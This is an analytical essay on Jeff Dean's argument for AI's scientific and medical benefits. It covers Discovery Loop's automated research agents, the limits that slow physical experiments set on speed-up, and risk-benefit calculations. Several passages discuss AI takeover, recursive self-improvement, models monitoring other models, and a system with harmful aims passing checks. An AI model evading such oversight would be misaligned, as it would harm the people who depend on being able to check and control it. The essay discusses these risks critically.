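Contrails are the ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air, and Cuéllar and colleagues attribute about 35% of aviation's warming effect to them. Google's model forecasts where they will form so that pilots can fly above or below those areas. The 54% reduction in contrails that the 2024 paper cites came from 70 test flights with American Airlines in 2023. A peer-reviewed account of the work reported a 64% reduction, with flights that changed altitude burning 2% more fuel. Neither reduction figure is precise because there were so few flights.

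*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomised about 2,400 American Airlines flights across the Atlantic. For half of them, the airline's planning software offered a route that avoided contrails. Flights that flew such a route produced roughly 60% fewer contrails, so the forecasts seem to work. But the reduction across all the flights that could have had one was only about 12%, because the airline used the routes on a small minority of flights. The 12% figure is the relevant one for the trial's climate benefit. It could rise a lot if airlines had a reason to accept the routes, which depends more on regulators and airline managers than on machine learning.

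### Where the method works

Hassabis has said that he looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction met all of these criteria, and so does weather forecasting, another of the 2024 paper's examples. Forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days, and DeepMind's GraphCast had 39 years of reconstructed global weather to train on. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures in its test. Adoption is better evidence of usefulness than any citation count, and the European weather centre that runs that conventional system put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025.

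GNoME also had data, a simulator and a clear measure, the stability of a crystal, and it did very well by that measure. But stability alone doesn't make a crystal useful. Someone who wants a better battery needs to know how well the material conducts ions, whether a factory can make it and how it behaves after a thousand charges. Drug design has the same gap between what is easy to score (binding) and what matters (whether the patient recovers). So the condition that Discovery Loop sets for its method, that a problem have "measurable outcomes", is necessary but not sufficient. The measurement also has to be close to the goal and practical to repeat many times.

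### Discovery Loop's method

Discovery Loop describes research as a cycle in which a scientist proposes an experiment, implements and runs it, examines the results, and uses them to choose the next one. The company wants AI agents to carry out the whole cycle, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. People would still decide which problem to work on and what counts as an improvement.

This goes well beyond the first step proposed by Cuéllar and colleagues in the 2024 paper, an aide for scientists that would help with grant applications and pick out relevant new papers. After that, they proposed a more powerful "collaborator" that would keep a human involved. They had in mind a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI might let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

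Google researchers worked on this idea in 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, now another of Discovery Loop's founders, had one neural network design others for recognising images. The system proposed a design, trained it, measured its accuracy and used the score to improve its next proposal. It tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors. Dean discussed this line of work at a Stanford conference on 28 October 2026, where Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026) lists him as a keynote speaker. According to 刘, Dean said researchers originally had to write complicated programs to specify which designs the system could try, but can now describe the goal in ordinary language and leave an agent to design the models, run the experiments and adjust.

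Dean illustrated the time saved with an experiment that finishes at two in the morning. A human researcher would look at the results at eight, but an automated system can read them at once and start the next experiment. In a large project, it can also combine results from several teams that would otherwise have to meet to share their findings.

Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning research and engineering, along with hardware design. It is using the tools on its own systems first because, Jacobs and Dean say, this gives them rapid feedback. Machine learning also suits automated experimentation because each experiment is a program that produces a number, and the company owns the computers. Dean told the Stanford audience that the long-term aim is to make experts in a field 20 to 50 times as productive, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

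Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who interviewed Dean on stage, asked whether this approach would tilt science towards trial and error, given that Newton and Einstein achieved so much by thinking. Dean replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two, since a system could also propose theories to fit existing data and look for simpler ones that explain more. He added that a system with experience of many fields might notice connections that specialists miss. Both are reasonable hopes, although a theory's depth is much harder to score than its fit to the data.

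### Results by December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.2 billion. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, names Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. The other investors include Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. John Hennessy, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Li, whose questions at Stanford were fairly sceptical, also invested. The company did not disclose its valuation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, cites an August report of talks at a valuation of around $10 billion.

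Discovery Loop had 43 staff by then. They had built their own systems for tracking versions of code, storing files and scheduling work across computers, to control how each experiment is written and when and where it runs. Dean writes that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. In October he had said about 20 were running. The figures are compatible if the larger one is a total to date and each loop is short, but the company hasn't said what counts as a loop or how many improved anything.

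Dean also writes that "based on various metrics" the company's productivity per person is at least ten times what its staff have seen elsewhere. He doesn't name the metrics or the comparison. Even a well-measured tenfold gap would be hard to attribute to the technology, because the staff are exceptional. Three of the 43 hold the ACM Prize in Computing, and a small team of people like that, with ample computing power, would probably produce more per person than most groups even with ordinary tools.

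The announcement contains no result in science or medicine. Dean says the company has begun sharing early results with a small group of interested companies. Four months is a short time, and the founders had said they would begin with machine learning, so the lack of scientific or medical results doesn't count against them. But it means the investors are paying for the founders' record and the idea.

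### The limit set by physical experiments

At Stanford, Dean said he has long been interested in AI for medical research, but the company will begin with digital fields. In biomedicine and materials science, the equipment, measurements and materials limit the pace of research. Even in machine learning, he said, training a model takes computer time, however quickly the system decides what to train next.

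An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine learning experiment runs for six hours, and the researcher needs the rest of the day to return to it, analyse the results and prepare the next one. A biologist's experiment takes ten days, because cells grow at their own speed, followed by five days of analysis and planning. Now suppose AI instantly does everything except run the experiment.

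| Illustrative research cycle | Machine learning | Cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment | 6 hours | 10 days |
| Waiting, analysis and planning | 18 hours | 5 days |
| Full cycle today | 24 hours | 15 days |
| Full cycle with instant analysis and planning | 6 hours | 10 days |
| Speed-up | 4 times | 1.5 times |

The maximum speed-up is the old cycle time divided by the time automation can't remove. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Hennessy and David Patterson, two of Dean's co-authors on the 2024 paper, teach it in their standard textbook. For the biologist's cycle to run 20 times as fast, the experiment could take no more than 18 hours, a twentieth of the original 15 days. For it to run 50 times as fast, the limit would be about seven hours. As long as the cells need ten days, better AI reasoning can't achieve either speed-up.

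But Dean's target is for the productivity of experts, which can rise without shorter cycles. One biologist with good software and enough robots might supervise 20 experiments at once. This helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, as in testing a thousand molecules against one protein, but much less when each depends on the previous result. A better system might also choose more informative experiments, so that a project needs ten cycles instead of thirty. The table leaves out this gain, which could be the largest in biology.

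Clinical trials are harder to speed up. A trial that measures survival over five years takes at least five years, and Amodei's own essay lists the speed of cells, animals and human trials among the limits on even a very capable AI. Simulation is a partial solution, because a good enough simulator lets researchers run experiments on a computer instead of in a laboratory. AlphaFold did something close to this for protein structures, after laboratories had spent fifty years filling the Protein Data Bank. Nobody has a comparable archive of how drugs act in the human body, and building one would take many slow experiments.

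## How Dean weighs benefits against risks

The gains in medicine and science may be large even if they come slowly, and Dean's case depends on how they compare with the risks. The fullest comparison he has put his name to is in the 2024 paper, which he wrote with eight other people and might have written differently alone.

### Between accelerationists and doomers

Cuéllar and colleagues place themselves between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to end in disaster. They reject both a hands-off approach and what they call overregulation, and they ask AI researchers to work deliberately for the common good. Their interviews with two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and John Jumper, led them to five guidelines:

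1. Design AI to work with people, who can step in when it goes wrong.
2. Raise productivity in fields where doing so creates jobs.
3. Automate drudgery first.
4. Expect different effects in different countries, since rich ones worry about professionals losing work and poor ones have too few professionals.
5. Measure results properly, with randomised trials where the stakes are high and monitoring after release.

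The advice about jobs relies on what economists call elastic demand. Suppose better tools double what a programmer can produce and halve the price of a program. If customers then buy three times as many programs, employers need 50% more programmers. If customers buy only 20% more, employers need 40% fewer. The paper points out that the US had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, while farm jobs fell by three-quarters between 1940 and 2020. But this arithmetic assumes people still do the work. If software can do the whole job, extra demand for programs doesn't create work for programmers.

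Dean repeated the advice in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prizewinning and young researchers. Mihai (2025) reports in *Shaping AI for the People* that he said AI focused on productivity is better than AI that replaces labour, and that removing drudgery should come first. Less than a year later, Discovery Loop's founders asked readers to imagine "a handful of people" doing research faster and better than massive teams do today. That goes far beyond relieving scientists of paperwork, although cheaper research might lead to so much more of it that the number of jobs for scientists increases.

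Cuéllar and colleagues would regulate AI mostly through existing law. They suggest that careful interpretation of current law might deal with 80% to 90% of the policy problems, though they don't say how they arrived at the figure. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and US regulators already oversee medical devices that contain it. The group wants new rules for the gaps, such as safety tests and backups for AI that runs power grids or air traffic control. Its other policy principles include published impact assessments, checks for bias across groups of people, public investment where the market falls short, and frequent revision of the rules.

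### Milestones, prizes and the Laude Institute

The paper lists 18 milestones for researchers, including a system that retrains low-paid workers within six months, a tutor for every child, a body that judges whether images are fake, and a practical procedure for auditing AI. None is specifically about keeping control of highly capable systems, although better audits could help with that.

The authors proposed a prize of at least $1 million for each milestone, funded by people who had grown rich in the computer industry. They listed 18 earlier prizes as evidence that prizes work. Twelve of these had paid out in full, after a median of three years. That record is encouraging, but the authors chose the examples, and the US government alone has backed more than 1,300 such prizes.

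The Laude Institute, a nonprofit founded by co-author Andy Konwinski, took up the plan. So far its programme has mostly paid teams to do research and has not rewarded them for reaching a milestone. Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) lists eight teams given $250,000 each and six months to plan a laboratory, plus 17 given $100,000 or $200,000 each. In November 2026 the Center for Edge Medicine (2026) announced that it was one of four winners in the final round, with $10 million to connect data from wearable devices with medical records and care. Prizes may come later, since Laude Institute's *Moonshots* required every seed team to define one.

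Dean and his co-authors had promised an independent selection committee, to ease fears that industry money would influence universities. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists the committee's 27 members. They include Dean and four of his co-authors, with David Patterson as chair. Bak-Coleman also found that eight academics on the committee belonged to teams that won money in the first round, and Laude's announcement confirms at least three. Members may have stepped aside when their teams came up, which would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. He adds that $17.25 million came from the US National Science Foundation. If so, taxpayers are covering about two-fifths of the roughly $44 million in awards, although the 2024 plan was for philanthropy to pay.

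### The risks discussed and the one set aside

Cuéllar and colleagues take several risks seriously, including job losses, false information (accidental and deliberate), and biased systems, such as speech recognition that works less well for Black speakers. They worry that people trust AI too much, for example by accepting an unsafe drug dose or assuming that software which finds some tumours has found them all. They also discuss the misuse of AI for hacking or designing weapons, and the danger that people will remove the safeguards from openly released models.

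The concern about overtrust undermines their first guideline, because a doctor who usually accepts the software's answer is a poor safeguard against its mistakes. Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell when the system is wrong and has time to check.

Dean and his co-authors give only a short section to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They say it deserves serious study but don't discuss it further, except to note that progress towards it may accelerate the benefits and risks they outline. Those risks don't include humans losing control of advanced AI. Limiting the scope this way is reasonable for a paper on near-term AI. But loss of control is the main reason people want to halt the development of AGI, so a comparison that leaves it out can't address their main concern.

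The January 2026 version, in Communications of the ACM, has no AGI section in its main text. Cuéllar and colleagues merged the advice on drudgery into the advice on teamwork, leaving four guidelines. They concentrated on four "moonshots": retraining workers, better civic discourse, broad medical AI, and a century of scientific progress in a decade. They also added advance market commitments, in which a government or company promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. They replaced the 80% to 90% estimate for existing law with "a large and underappreciated proportion".

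They were also more critical of their own industry. In 2024 they had used social networking as an example of how difficult it is to predict harmful side effects, but in 2026 they used it as an example of companies deploying technology "without fully considering societal impact beforehand".

### Self-improvement and control

Dean has said more about control in conversation than in print. In February 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Noam Shazeer, who also helped lead Gemini, and asked about AI systems that design better successors. Dean again took a position between people who expect such systems to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He described keeping AI from taking over as an engineering problem, and compared it to aircraft software, which has a good safety record even though its use is dangerous. Patel objected that an aircraft, unlike these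 AI systems, can't be left with a lot of computing power to produce a thousand generations of successors. Shazeer replied that checking text seems to be easier than writing it, so models could monitor other models.

Patel's objection is a good one. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the faults they found. That method works only if everyone else survives the failures and the next aircraft resembles the last one.

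At Stanford in October 2026, Fei-Fei Li pressed Dean on what Silicon Valley means by recursive self-improvement. 刘 reports that he answered with an example from medical imaging. An AI system might try many designs for a model that reads MRI scans and keep the most accurate. This is self-improvement of a kind, because the scan reader gets better, but the system proposing the designs is no better at research than before. The process becomes recursive only when that system improves its own ability to do research and then uses that ability to find further improvements.

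By that definition, Discovery Loop could well end up doing recursive self-improvement, because it is using its tools on its own systems first. This would happen if the experiments improved the agents that propose them.

Dean called the idea of unlimited acceleration unrealistic because even automated experiments take time. He is almost certainly right, but worries about control don't depend on unlimited acceleration. Systems might still change faster than anyone can check them, or a system with harmful aims might pass the checks at any speed. Liu also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a set of measurable tasks. METR thought AI's role in the research was probably an important cause. This rate is far from unlimited, but it nearly halves the time available for each round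 of safety work.

The limit on speed helps somewhat, because if training a new model takes months, people can test it along the way and restrict access to the computers. But companies have to choose to use that time, and Dean's automated overnight experiments save time by starting the next run before any human has looked at the last result.

### Whether the two mistakes are equal

The sentence that best sums up Dean's position first appears in the 2024 paper, where Cuéllar and colleagues write that "it can be as big a mistake" to ignore the benefits as to ignore the risks. It comes in a passage about policy, followed by a discussion of self-driving cars. The claim is plausible for cars because releasing bad ones kills people and so does holding back good ones. A regulator can therefore compare the deaths from each choice and correct an error in either direction.

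Human extinction is different because nobody could correct it afterwards, whereas a cure delayed by ten years can still arrive. It would arrive too late for many patients, though. About 60 million people die every year, so even if AI could eventually prevent only a small share of those deaths, a decade's delay would mean millions more deaths. Whether to delay therefore depends on the size of the risk and the benefit, and on what the delay would achieve.

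In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In his model, a person must choose between no advanced AI and AI that carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If everyone survives, incomes grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. The largest risk this person should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

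The table uses Jones's approach and assumes that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in a year, that the yearly chance of dying is 1%, and that the person discounts the future by a further 1% a year. In the last column, AI halves the chance of dying. Income is written as c, with today's level set at 1.

| Value of a year of life | Largest acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
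|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c (extra income loses value slowly) | 36% | 59% |
| 7 − 1/c (faster) | 5% | 29% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) (fastest) | 2% | 27% |

In the middle row, the person's expected future is worth 325 units without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer life. The acceptable risks are therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 5%, and 1 − 325/458, or about 29%. Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't have the diminishing returns that extra money does. In this row, no amount of income can make a year more than a sixth better than it is today.

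This supports Dean's decision to put medicine at the centre of his case. It also shows the weakness of the figure in Cuéllar and colleagues' conclusion, a possible rise in US economic growth from 1.4% to 3% a year. In two of the three rows, even much faster growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. No medical result so far comes close to halving the death rate.

The table compares AI now with no AI ever, but many critics are asking for a delay. If the person in the middle row could have the same AI and medical benefits ten years later, with no risk of extinction, waiting would be worth about 431 units. The largest risk worth taking to avoid the wait would then fall from 29% to about 6%. Someone with a terminal illness would accept a much higher risk, while someone who cares about future generations would accept a much lower one, since extinction would prevent those generations from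 existing.

Dean offers no such calculation and has put no number on the risk. His claim that the mistakes are equally bad is a reasonable warning against one-sided caution, but without a calculation it can't show that continuing at the present pace is better than slowing down.

### Medical gains without AGI

Specialised tools would avoid much of this trade-off if they could deliver the medical benefits on their own. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues for this approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these, but stop companies from building systems with all three.

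A footnote by Cuéllar and colleagues helps Dean's case. Discussing Dario Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in biology, they write that the AI behind it needn't be AGI because "it only needs to be an expert in one domain". AlphaFold and the systems that read retinal photographs and mammograms fit that description well, though Amodei himself described a much broader AI, with Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields.

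Medicine is now moving towards general models, though. Google's systems for taking patients' histories and for advising people on data from their wearables run on general-purpose language models. A general model has advantages in medicine because a doctor's work combines conversation, images, test results and research.

Aguirre could still accept a general model that answers a doctor's questions and takes no action on its own, because it lacks autonomy. Discovery Loop's plan conflicts with his proposal more directly, because it aims for capable agents that run research in many fields with little supervision. Dean would need to show that such agents bring medical benefits that more limited tools can't. He may be able to, especially in research that crosses several fields, but the successes he has cited so far mostly come from the kind of tools Aguirre would keep.

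### Biological misuse

Specialised tools carry risks too. AI that helps scientists understand viruses or design proteins might also help someone deliberately cause an outbreak, so some of the danger comes from the same research as the medical benefits.

In July 2026, while Dean was still its chief scientist, Google DeepMind published a joint plan with Isomorphic Labs. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) describes it as a bet that the models that could create new biological risks can also help prevent them. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) lists more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers. The two companies test models for dangerous uses and monitor them after release, work on cheaper ways to spot new outbreaks, and give trusted researchers access to tools for designing vaccines and drugs. They are also trying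 to adapt a digital watermark so that firms that make DNA to order can recognise AI-designed sequences.

These are sensible measures, and better detection would also help against natural outbreaks. But a watermark protects people only if the attacker used a model that adds one and the DNA firm checks for it. And although AI may design a vaccine in days, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the infection spreads.

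### Commercial interest

Dean had a financial interest in AI throughout the years he made this case, and now runs a company built on it. Several of his co-authors have similar interests. John Hennessy chairs Alphabet, and Konwinski co-founded the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and people who build AI know things about it that outsiders don't. But the argument depends on several judgements, such as which risks to discuss and how much weight to give them, and a financial interest can influence those judgements without anyone being dishonest.

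In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, discussed the energy use, biases and misleading fluency of large language models. Dean told staff that it was submitted for internal review only a day before its deadline, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru's colleagues said that Google rarely enforced its two-week rule for reviews. Dean also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says that she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google fired her. Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been fair, but a revision could have addressed them, so they don't really explain why Google wanted it withdrawn.

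Discovery Loop's status as a public benefit corporation gives it some protection against commercial pressure. In Delaware, where most such companies register, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the public purpose in its charter. A director can therefore turn down a profitable project for the sake of that purpose with less fear that investors will sue.

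The law does much less to force a director to turn one down. Courts generally accept the balance directors strike if they are informed and have no personal conflict of interest. The company has to report on its public purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require more. It does not have to undergo outside safety tests, publish its results or limit recursive self-improvement. Discovery Loop's website states a mission to improve people's lives, but gives no conditions under which the company would slow down or stop. If its directors neglected the public purpose, patients and the public could not sue them for it, because only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2%, can do so.
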